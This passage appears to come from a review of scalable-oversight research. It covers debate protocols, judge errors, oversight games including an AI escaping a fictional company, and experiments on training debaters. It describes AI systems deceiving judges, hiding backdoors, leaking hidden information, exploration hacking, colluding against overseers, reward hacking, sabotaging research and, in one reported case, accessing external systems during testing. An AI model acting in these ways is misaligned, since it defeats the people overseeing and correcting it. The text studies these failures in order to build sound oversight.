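The Guard therefore has a 9% chance of winning against a Houdini rated 400 points higher. The researchers then fitted curves showing how ratings in each game rise with general ability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They used these curves to predict how often oversight would succeed if the final Houdini were 400 points above the first Guard in general ability.

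| Game | What the Houdini does | Predicted success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hides among five villagers and eliminates them one by one | 13.5% |
| Debate | Tries to mislead a judge who hears both sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a malfunction in a program that still passes its original tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

A judge who picks a side at random in debate is right half the time, so the result for debate is barely better than chance. Random play almost never wins the other games.

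The predictions already assume the best number of steps. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply their probabilities. Suppose the final Houdini is 500 points above the first Guard in general ability and 300 points above it in the game, and that each extra point of general ability adds one point in the game. A single step succeeds 15% of the time. With one model in between, the Houdini at each step is only 50 points ahead in the game, so each step succeeds 43% of the time and both succeed 18% of the time. With two models in between, each step succeeds 55% of the time, but all three succeed only 16% of the time.

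Extra steps help much more when the game strongly favours the Guard at equal ability. In some hypothetical cases, they raise the calculated chance of success from about 5% to about 95%. When the game favours the Houdini at equal ability, a single step is best.

Nobody ran a complete chain of overseers. The 14 models in the study spanned only 274 points of general ability, so even the predictions for a 400-point gap extrapolate beyond any pair that played. The calculation also assumes that a Houdini becomes a trustworthy Guard once the previous Guard has beaten it. This assumption closely resembles the inductive step that Leike and colleagues left unproved. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another, so errors could grow or shrink along the chain.

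The strongest model in the study was an early 2025 version of GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. The Houdinis were also prompted to deceive, with no special training for it. In the code game, more capable models produced more working backdoors, but Guards caught the working ones just as often. A Houdini trained to avoid detection might do much better.

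## What happens to the guarantee when the judge errs or can be influenced?

A sound protocol reproduces the judge's mistakes, and the damage depends on the kind of mistake. A lawyer acting as judge makes a random error if she is tired and misreads a clause she would read correctly the next day. Her errors are systematic if she never learned some branch of law, because she and colleagues with the same training will misjudge the same clauses every time. An AI system can also induce an error by wording a question so that she answers it differently than she would a plainer version.

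Majority voting works well against random errors. If three lawyers are each wrong 20% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If all three lawyers are wrong on the same fifth of the questions, voting does not reduce the error rate. The last column below shows a mixed case, in which the lawyers are all wrong on the same 10% of questions and make independent errors on the rest.

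| Lawyers voting | Independent errors | Shared errors | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 20% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 20% | 11.0% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 20% | 10.0% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 20% | 10.0% |

A single lawyer has the same error rate in all three columns, so her record alone doesn't show whether more votes would help. Agreement between lawyers doesn't show this either, because they agree perfectly on the questions in their shared blind spot. The version of doubly-efficient debate for judges whose answers vary covers only random variation.

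There are reasons to expect shared errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in scalable oversight. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that alignment research contains many tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They expect undetected errors in such work even if no AI system tries to sabotage it.

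### Steering towards the judge's mistakes

Let e(x) be the probability that the judge is wrong on question x, and μ(x) the frequency of x in ordinary work. The judge's average error is Σ μ(x)e(x), but a dishonest party that can choose the question will pick the one with the largest e(x). Suppose a lawyer is right about 99% of clauses but always approves one unusual kind of indemnity that could ruin her client. Her average error is only 1%, but a drafter who knows about this weakness can include the indemnity and get the contract approved every time.

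An honest opponent cannot prevent a wrong ruling when the judge misjudges the decisive evidence. Suppose that in a cross-examination, Alice falsely records that page 140 is harmless. Bob correctly points to page 140, but the lawyer judging the dispute reads it, misses the danger, and rules for Alice. Repeating the debate leads back to the same page. A dishonest Bob can also exploit the lawyer's mistakes by disputing a harmless clause that she wrongly thinks is dangerous, so both soundness and completeness fail.

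It is harder for the drafter to get a false conclusion accepted if reaching it takes more than a few wrong answers. In the social science example, Alice reported 66 good papers out of 99, so her conclusion could be false only if she lied about at least 17 of them. To escape every check, she would need at least 17 papers that the judge wrongly accepts.

### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, builds a protocol on this idea. It assumes that the judge makes few errors, without assuming anyone can say in advance where they are:

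Pr[the judge is wrong on x] ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

Before the debate, Bob chooses a set of questions whose total probability under μ is at most ε. If the judge has to answer one of these questions, Bob may replace her answer with any answer he likes.

Suppose μ covers 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule the judge on ten of them. If Alice's conclusion is false, an honest Bob can correct the answers that the judge gets wrong, and the debate proceeds as if the judge made no mistakes. But if Alice is right, a dishonest Bob can reverse ten correct answers. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can therefore win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any ε fraction of questions. For example, if all 99 judgements in her argument are favourable, ten reversals leave 89, which is enough for a conclusion that needs a majority, but a single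 reversal defeats a conclusion that needs all 99.

Irving points out that the guarantee depends on the choice of μ, the distribution of questions used to measure the judge's error rate. If μ describes the questions people normally meet, a 1% error rate is a poor guide to how often the judge will err in a debate, because trained debaters may ask very strange questions. Out of a million ordinary questions, they could settle on the 10,000 that the judge gets wrong. The alternative is to measure errors on the questions that trained debaters put to the judge. An overseer can identify those questions by observing the debaters, but must still assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

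Bob's list of questions could also be far too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, once the top-level question is known. The overseer asks Cliff whether to overrule the judge on a given question and resets him after each reply so that he can't adapt his list. The overseer also samples questions from μ to check that Cliff doesn't overrule the judge too often. Cliff would need to do a lot of thinking before the debate starts, and Irving does not know how to let him build the list during the debate.

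In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known right answer. Irving replied that on some questions a larger team of experts with more time could give better answers to compare against, if μ is known. Otherwise, an overseer could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. He conceded that this sets ε based on competitiveness rather than safety, so it can't support a claim of soundness.

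Wei Dai also worried that Bob could overrule the judge on everything relevant to one question, since the relevant material may be a tiny part of μ. This is a serious problem for contracts. If μ covers every page of 10,000 contracts, each 200 pages long, an ε of 1% lets Bob overrule the judge on 20,000 pages. He could overrule the judge on all 200 pages of the contract in dispute and still have 19,800 left. Alice could then win only with evidence from well beyond the contract, which she is unlikely to have.

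Another approach is to work out what the judge wrongly believes and reinterpret her verdict accordingly. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, illustrate this with an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching a video sometimes gave it credit when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the trainer knows that they believed the hand had grasped it, the trainer can treat their approval as evidence that they value grasping, and reward actual grasping. Lang and Forré prove that, under certain conditions, such feedback is enough to recover what people value. However, the trainer needs an adequate model of people's beliefs, and Lang and Forré offer only a preliminary proposal for building one. Any gap in that model would give a dishonest system another way to escape detection.

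### When a person carries out the check badly

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* considers claims that are either true or false, checked by a person who may make mistakes. A language model makes a claim, such as that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the person reviews it in at most T rounds. In each round, the person asks for a detail, the model supplies it, and the person carries out a prescribed check. The person rejects the claim if any check fails or the rounds run out.

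Two numbers describe each round. The false-pass bound q is the largest probability that a correctly executed check passes a false claim, whatever the model replies. The execution bound c is the smallest probability that the person carries out the check correctly. A false claim fails at least when the person makes no mistake and the check exposes the error, so it passes with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

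The person keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄, and the person accepts once it reaches 1/δ, where δ is the soundness error they will tolerate. If the claim is false, each check multiplies the score by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise sets it to zero, so the score doesn't grow on average. The same is true of a gambler's money in a game that is fair at best, where a gambler who starts with £1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. Likewise, the person accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, even if the model adapts its replies to everything said so far.

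The person can also reject a true claim. Let a be the smallest probability that an honest model gives an adequate reply. If an error-free review takes n checks, the person accepts a true claim with probability at least (ac)ⁿ, because every reply and every check has to go right.

Take the claim that the product of two large matrices A and B is C. The person picks a random list t of zeros and ones and checks whether A(Bt) equals Ct, which is much less work than multiplying A by B. If C contains an error, changing one particular entry of t changes whether the two sides can agree, so at least half of all lists expose it and q = 1/2. With a = c = 0.99:

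q̄ = 1 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505

accepts a false claim after five checks: at most 0.505⁵ ≈ 3.3%

accepts a true claim after five checks: at least (0.99 × 0.99)⁵ ≈ 90.4%

Exactly five checks are needed to guarantee that the person accepts at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. With four checks, the person could accept up to 6.5% of false claims, and with six, the guarantee for true claims falls to 88.6%. Multiplying the matrices directly would be an exact check, but a person who gets this longer calculation right only 93.8% of the time could accept up to 6.2% of false claims. Several easy checks can therefore give a better guarantee than one thorough check that is hard to carry out.

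The result is much worse for the schedule. If it has 100 requirements and the person checks one at random, they miss a single conflict with probability 0.99. With c = 0.9, reaching δ = 5% takes 332 passed checks. Even if the model replies perfectly, the lower bound on the probability of accepting a conflict-free schedule is 0.9³³², which is practically zero. Checking all 100 requirements once would be more sensible.

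These guarantees are only as strong as the bound c, which must hold after every possible conversation, including one in which the model's replies are accurate but so confusing that the person makes a mistake. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* acknowledges, an average success rate is not evidence for such a bound. No human took part in its experiments. In one, a language model defended deliberately wrong answers to 198 science questions before a smaller model acting as verifier. The verifier accepted 12 of the wrong answers, and 18 when the defender also had instructions to keep up a convincing defence and knew that the verifier was smaller. The difference could be due to chance, and neither count gives an upper bound on how often a better strategy could succeed.

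### How well AI systems persuade people

People change their minds in response to how much an AI system tells them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the listeners whether their partner was a person or an AI system. Among the human persuaders, untrained online workers could earn a £10 bonus, and the rest competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

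| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points, compared with a neutral chat | Gap to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and seen what it would have said in their place. In the fourth experiment, listeners could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. The effects on opinion had mostly faded five to ten months later, when the AI's was 1.9 points and the human persuaders' was no longer detectable.

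The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion, whether or not the claims were accurate. Listeners barely noticed inaccuracy. The share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

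This is bad news for a judge who relies on a single AI system. It is weaker evidence about debate, because the experiments had no opponent to point out the false claims. Both debaters would also produce text at the same speed, and a protocol can limit the length of their messages. The experiments measured changes of opinion on policy questions with no agreed right answer, so they can't show how often a liar would beat an honest opponent.

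Still, debate depends on the truth having an advantage. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found such an advantage in exploratory analyses of cases where a persuader and a listener disagreed, but it came almost entirely from listeners who were already right and confident. Unsure listeners were about as easy to move towards a wrong answer as towards a right one, and scalable oversight is meant for questions on which the judge is unsure.

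A judge that can't evaluate the arguments may be left undecided after hearing both sides. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which studied AI models as legal decision-makers, suggests that a one-sided argument can sway a model that can't evaluate it, but that a model must evaluate both sides to pick the stronger. If it can't, both should seem equally convincing. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports in its title a more encouraging result for human judges than for AI ones.

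Features of a debate that are unrelated to the truth can also influence the judge's decision. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), turn-based debates favoured whoever spoke second, and models tended to choose positions that matched the judge's views. An overseer can cancel the advantage of speaking second by running each debate in both orders. Appealing to the judge's existing opinions is harder to correct for, because the effect differs between judges.

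### What a debater can convey besides the verdict

An AI system may also influence a judge without causing any wrong verdicts. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and a debater could prove it in several ways, but the debater chooses evidence that also suggests someone neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict but also forms a view about who is to blame, which nobody asked the debater to argue and no opponent had reason to contest.

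Holland and colleagues describe this with two objectives. The task objective Φ is to win the debate, and the latent objective Ψ is whatever else the debater wants to achieve. It maximises

Φ + λΨ

where λ is the weight it gives to the latent objective, but it considers only strategies that still win with at least some required probability γ. The more ways there are to win, the more room it has.

In their main case, Ψ measures how much the messages reveal about a hidden fact Q that the verdict doesn't depend on:

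Ψ = H(Q | X) − H(Q | X, messages)

Here X is the question under debate, and H measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. The formula gives how much the messages reduce uncertainty about Q.

One of their examples can be adapted to contracts. A contract has four ruinous clauses, three in one half and one in the other, and each half is equally likely to hold the three. The debater has to name one ruinous clause. If it picks one of the four at random and the clause is in the first half, the probability that the first half holds three rises from 50% to 75%. That honest answer reveals about 0.19 bits of information about the arrangement. A debater that knows the arrangement could instead always name a clause from the half with three. Its answer would be just as correct, but a judge who knew about this habit would learn for certain which half holds three.

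The theorems concern the debate protocol for judges whose answers vary, in which Alice states a probability at each step and Bob objects if it looks wrong. Alice estimates each probability honestly, then shifts it up by Δ if Q is 1 and down by Δ if Q is −1. Small shifts look like ordinary sampling error. If Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is the protocol's precision parameter, her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation outputs yes. If the shifts are much larger, Bob objects and she loses.

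Over T steps, the information she reveals grows at least in proportion to

min(1, Δ²T)

as long as no step is nearly certain to go one way. With d = 150, the limit on Δ is 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. Δ²T then reaches 1 after 5.76 million steps, at which point the transcript reveals a fixed share of the hidden fact. (The paper's discussion section gives the faster rate ΔT, but the theorem supports only Δ²T.) So the leak is slow, though the long computations for which people want such a protocol could have that many steps.

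As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob object to a persistent bias over the last W steps, even if no single step looks wrong. Random errors tend to cancel out over many steps, while a constant shift does not. Bob can then catch any constant shift of at least

1/(d√W)

If Alice shifts her reports this much, she wins with probability at most 1/150, while an honest Alice with a true claim still wins with probability at least 3/5. For W = 10,000, the detectable shift falls from 1/2,400 to 1/15,000, and Alice would need about 225 million steps for Δ²T to reach 1.

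This check requires the judge to sample answers for every step in the window if Bob objects. At the roughly 20 million answers per step that the original protocol requires, a window of 10,000 steps would take 200 billion. The check also detects only a bias in one direction. If Alice alternates between shifting up and shifting down, in a pattern known to someone reading the transcript, her errors average out to zero and Bob has nothing to object to. The check also doesn't restrict which of several true statements Alice chooses to make, as with the bridge and the four clauses. Holland and colleagues claim only that it limits the one strategy they studied.

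## Do trained models behave as the proofs require?

The theorems about debate describe players that play optimally or nearly so. They apply to trained models only if training has brought both debaters close to an equilibrium, the debaters have tried the arguments that would win, they do not cooperate against the judge, and they behave in use as they did in training. The proofs assume these four conditions without establishing them.

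### How close to equilibrium is close enough?

Training may never settle into an equilibrium. In matching pennies, Anna wins if the two coins match and Ben wins if they differ. Suppose each learns by switching to whatever would have won the last round. If both start with heads, Anna wins, so Ben switches to tails. Ben then wins, so Anna switches to tails. They cycle through the same four combinations forever, although the game has an equilibrium in which both choose by tossing their coins.

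If training does settle, it reaches at best an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain more than some small amount α by changing strategy. That still leaves room for lies. Suppose a debater lies on a fraction f of questions, and each lie costs it c in expected reward compared with an honest answer. Giving up lying would gain it f × c, so the equilibrium guarantees only that

f ≤ α/c

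With α = 0.01 and c = 0.2, the debater could still lie on 5% of questions. In the earlier example of prover-estimator debate with three splits, Alice might gain as little as 1/256 from honesty. Then α/c is 2.56, so she could lie on every question. To bring the limit back to 5%, training would have to come within about 0.0002 of equilibrium.

A model can also get stuck at a local equilibrium, where no small change to its weights would increase its reward. The theorems concern global equilibria, where no change of any size would increase it. A reward curve that has levelled off is evidence only of a local equilibrium.

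### Arguments that neither debater tries

Training can reward a behavior only if the model tries it. Suppose an objection would expose one of Alice's lies, but Bob raises it in only one debate in a million. Over 100,000 debates, he has only about a 10% chance of ever raising it. If he doesn't, training never rewards it, and both scores can level off as though the debaters had reached equilibrium.

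Bob might miss the objection by accident, or he might avoid it deliberately. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, call this deliberate avoidance "exploration hacking". A model avoids strategies that would earn a high reward so that training does not reinforce them. A debater, for instance, might withhold good counterarguments that it doesn't want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues suspect that exploration hacking is the main way training could settle on the wrong behaviour, though they call this "mostly a hunch".

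Buhl and colleagues want developers to obtain exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that a model is not giving up much reward, but they admit that nobody knows how to get robust ones. One of their ideas is to keep Alice fixed, train Bob further and see whether her reward falls. This would expose a Bob who had overlooked an objection, but it seems weaker against a Bob who is avoiding one, since he can keep avoiding it during the extra training. Still, they have a good reason to prefer this problem to detecting a scheming model, because scheming is hard to define, while lost reward is a fairly precise quantity.

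Debaters could also collude. The rewards in a debate add up to a fixed amount, so the debaters cannot both get a higher reward by cooperating. Collusion has to serve some other goal, such as getting a false research result accepted. Bob would then have to let Alice's lie pass and accept a lower score. If he objected even occasionally, training would reward the objection and the collusion would tend to break down, so it can last only if he almost never objects. This makes it exploration hacking by two players. Developers often train one model to play both sides, and two copies with the same goals may easily keep colluding.

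People cannot judge every training debate, so Buhl and colleagues expect a model that simulates human judgement to do most of the judging. That model might also deliberately misrepresent what people would say. They suggest testing whether it is capable of such deception, but it is an open question whether a model can be good enough to judge the debates without also being capable of deception.

### A safety case built on debate

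Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by inventing results. The system works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, which replaces one to two weeks of human work. It returns something like a research paper, and the company resets the datacentre. The safety case rests on four claims:

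1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. In use, the error rate does not rise above a somewhat larger limit ε, because training continues.
4. A system with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

Soundness theorems apply mainly to the claim about ε′, and cover only half of it. People cannot check the system's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure, M, that follows every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge every final question. A proof has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M with a tiny fraction of the resources. The developer then needs other evidence that M's answers are mostly true.

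M could be wrong even with careful judges, because some expert knowledge is hard to argue step by step. A false argument may also use one word in two senses, in branches that no judge compares. Cross-examination could expose the change in meaning, but prover-estimator debate, which Buhl and colleagues had in mind for their sketch, doesn't include it.

They do not think anyone can make a strong case of this kind with current techniques. The sketch is still useful because it separates what a theorem could establish from what a developer would have to measure.

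### When a small error rate is enough

Suppose the research system takes 1,000 actions in a run and ε is 1%, so it makes ten mistakes on average. Suppose also that sabotaging a paper without getting caught takes at least 30 bad actions. If mistakes were independent, the chance of 30 or more in one run would be about one in five million.

A system that wants to sabotage the work would not spread its mistakes at random. It could behave perfectly in two runs out of three and take 30 bad actions in the remaining one, which also averages ten per run. The average alone gives only

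Pr[at least 30 bad actions in a run] ≤ 10/30 = 1/3

Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does the worst possible damage, and they rely on resets to stop errors from accumulating across runs. But the system in this example could sabotage each run at random with probability 1/3, which requires no memory of earlier runs. The developer therefore has to show that the error rate stays low within each run, not just on average over many runs.

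Further training is needed because the system may behave worse in use than it did in training. It may meet new kinds of question, or it may have behaved well only because it recognised that it was in training. Buhl and colleagues would therefore keep running debates about its actions during use and retrain it after every k actions. If the system suddenly began to behave badly, it could take up to k bad actions before the next update. If each action can do at most h harm, those actions can do at most hk, and a setting is low-stakes if hk is small compared with everything at stake. With k = 100 and mistakes that each waste at most £1,000 of computing time, the company would lose up to £100,000 before the system was retrained.

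Over T decisions, the total loss compared with a perfectly aligned system is then at most proportional to

hk√T + hε′T

The first term comes from the delay before retraining. It shrinks per decision as T grows, because √T/T tends to zero. The second term comes from mistakes that debate fails to catch, and it stays at hε′ per decision however long training continues.

Retraining is no help if a single mistake is catastrophic. At ε = 1%, the chance of at least one mistake in 1,000 independent actions is

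1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

To keep this below 1%, ε would have to be about one in 100,000 for one run and about one in ten million for 100 runs. Buhl and colleagues hope to extend the argument by debating candidate actions before the system carries them out. They also think people may judge the most serious mistakes more reliably than minor ones, but they are far from confident about either idea.

Whether a setting is low-stakes also depends on ordinary computer security. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI tightened its sandboxing and network access and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. If a research system can get out of its datacentre, the limit on how much harm one action can do no longer holds, even if debate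 works as intended.

### What early experiments could show

An experiment measures how often one particular dishonest model succeeds, so it gives only a lower bound on the soundness error. If nobody optimised that model to win, the true error could be much higher. An experiment in which debate helps an honest judge may therefore be encouraging for practical use but provide very little evidence about soundness.

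Most early experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found debate helpful in this setting. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared the two on mathematics, code and logic problems that the judge could see in full, and found that debate had a smaller advantage.

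According to Arcadia Alignment, a research group, both 2024 experiments made some effort to strengthen the liar's arguments. Khan and colleagues generated several arguments and kept the one the judge favoured. Kenton and colleagues kept the one that a language model found most persuasive. Neither method changes the debater model, so both can select only from arguments the model already tends to produce.

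Samuel Arnesen and colleagues went further in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) by training the debaters. The model debated copies of itself about short stories, and each side had to defend the wrong answer half the time. According to a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, debate was the only method they tested in which judges became significantly more accurate as the debaters became stronger. This is better evidence than an experiment with an untrained liar. But the judge lacked only the text of the story, and a debater could often supply what was missing by quoting it. The task is harder for a judge who has all the evidence but cannot follow the reasoning.

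### Judges facing untrained debaters

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports five experiments with 507 people. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, with three turns of up to 100 words per side. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read one debate and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the people to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

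Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, there was no real change (51.3% before, 48.8% after). When groups of people read a debate and the researchers combined their answers by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

These are real improvements, but individual judges still chose the false statement 42% of the time. The debater defending it was told to do so but was not trained to win. The experiment supports debate as an aid to people, but a trained debater might persuade judges more often, so 42% is a discouraging lower limit on debate's soundness error.

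Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%. That fall could be due to chance.

Elasky and colleagues investigated why debate helps some AI judges and not others. A stronger model solved programming or logic problems, a critic from the same model agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The table compares this setup with consultancy and gives the gain in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

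| Debater and judge | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

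The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge checked much less on its own once it had a critique to read. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could measure both conditions before relying on a debate.

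A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further replies made no measurable difference. The debaters were untrained, and none had to defend a view it had judged false. The experiment therefore measures how much a mostly cooperative critic helps, not whether the protocol is sound.

### Debaters trained against a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment so far. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, served as a fixed judge. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

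In the baseline, Alice wrote a solution, the judge voted on it eight times, and her reward was the share of votes in her favour. In the debate version, Bob wrote a short critique before the judge voted, and his reward was the remaining share of the votes. The same model played Alice and Bob. A further run rewarded Alice for correct answers, to show roughly how well training could go.

| Training signal | Best accuracy on new problems |
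|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who has read a critique | 74.7% |
| Known right answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. More importantly, it kept Alice's accuracy near its peak as training continued. With the judge alone, her accuracy fell after the peak while her reward kept rising, because she learned to win approval in ways that had nothing to do with the mathematics. The stability under debate is valuable because a developer who has no right answers to check against cannot tell when to stop training.

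Both sides trained to win, and Alice's reward for an accepted answer was the same whether it was right or wrong, so this is a much better test of soundness than experiments with untrained debaters. The result is still an average over one kind of problem, against the strategies that one training process found.

The game also needed a limit on the length of critiques. Without one, Bob soon won almost every debate, whether or not Alice was right. Limits of 50 to 150 words restored the balance but stopped Bob from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They contrast their result with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues on easier problems, where solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge.

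Training led the models to follow the reward over their instructions. In some runs, Bob's prompt told him to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely did later, because agreeing with Alice earned him nothing. In other runs, Alice's prompt told her to give wrong answers, and she learned to ignore it. These results are encouraging, but Kenton and colleagues call the test fairly mild. A model that had learned to be dishonest in earlier training might be harder to correct, particularly if it also avoided the strategies that training would reward.

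They also looked for signs of equilibrium by matching each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice seemed to stop improving after about 40% of the training and Bob after about 25%, and their strategies did not cycle. This is consistent with a local equilibrium.

Another test suggests that Bob had ability he wasn't using. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when the researchers rewarded him directly for it, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy to learn from. A theorem that assumes the judge always recognises a decisive argument does not cover this situation.

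Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to 50 words. Alice's accuracy then held up best when an extra round let her answer Bob's critique, and it came close to her accuracy with the stronger judge and a single critique.

### Does the critic need training?

Training is expensive, so Arcadia Alignment tried a substitute. For each of 28 problems, the group generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, at about $500 a problem. It then calculated what would happen if each side drew n candidates at random and used the one that served it best. With N candidates ranked from worst to best, the candidate in position i wins the draw with probability

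(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ

For N = 50 and n = 10, the top candidate wins about 18% of the time, and a candidate from the bottom half wins about once in 1,000 draws. Increasing n puts more pressure on a player and requires no training.

On programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy. With a critique added, choosing this way raised accuracy instead, and it made almost no difference whether the critique was ordinary or chosen to hurt Alice most. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, however, a critic that did not train alongside Alice gave no improvement over the judge alone.

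The difference in pressure may explain this. An ordinary critic can cope with the best of ten solutions, but after long training Alice may learn to get past any fixed critic. Arcadia Alignment considers the question open because its samples were too small to detect a modest effect. Choosing among ready-made answers also cannot uncover strategies that the model would almost never try, which soundness must also cover.

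### An attempt at prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to play prover-estimator debate about long stories. A much stronger model replaced the human judge.

Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and his probabilities for many subclaims stayed near 50%. Alice's average reward remained at or below zero, and with the smallest model her behaviour barely changed during training. Her subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

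Guan and Hou conclude that the problem is structural, in that training may not be able to find an equilibrium that exists in theory. They may well be right, and the tiny rewards for honesty in the corrected theorem support this, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. The models could barely play the game, the debates were shallow, and Bob learned from the stronger model's verdicts on his subclaims instead of from the debate's own reward. Since Alice never learned to win, the experiment doesn't show whether a capable liar would have beaten Bob. Guan and Hou also did not test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol was meant to address.

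### Training the verifier against a misleading prover

Most of these experiments train the debaters but not the judge. In prover-verifier training, which Anil and colleagues introduced in *Learning to give checkable answers with prover-verifier games* (2021), the verifier learns too. A verifier tries to find the right answer, while a more powerful prover tries to persuade it of a particular answer, right or wrong.

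Kirchner and colleagues (2024) applied this to language models that solve school mathematics problems. They trained a helpful prover to write correct solutions that a small verifier would accept, and a misleading prover to write wrong solutions that the verifier would accept. They then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process. The verifier became harder to fool, and people with little time found the helpful prover's solutions easier to check, but the misleading prover's solutions became harder for people to judge correctly. Elasky and colleagues note that the method is meant to produce reasoning that is easy to follow rather than conclusions that are true.

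Later work has used parts of this approach. Bukharin and colleagues follow a similar pattern when they train reward models adversarially. Anthropic (2023) had already planned to combine debaters trained by self-play with a judge trained on questions whose answers the experimenters knew.

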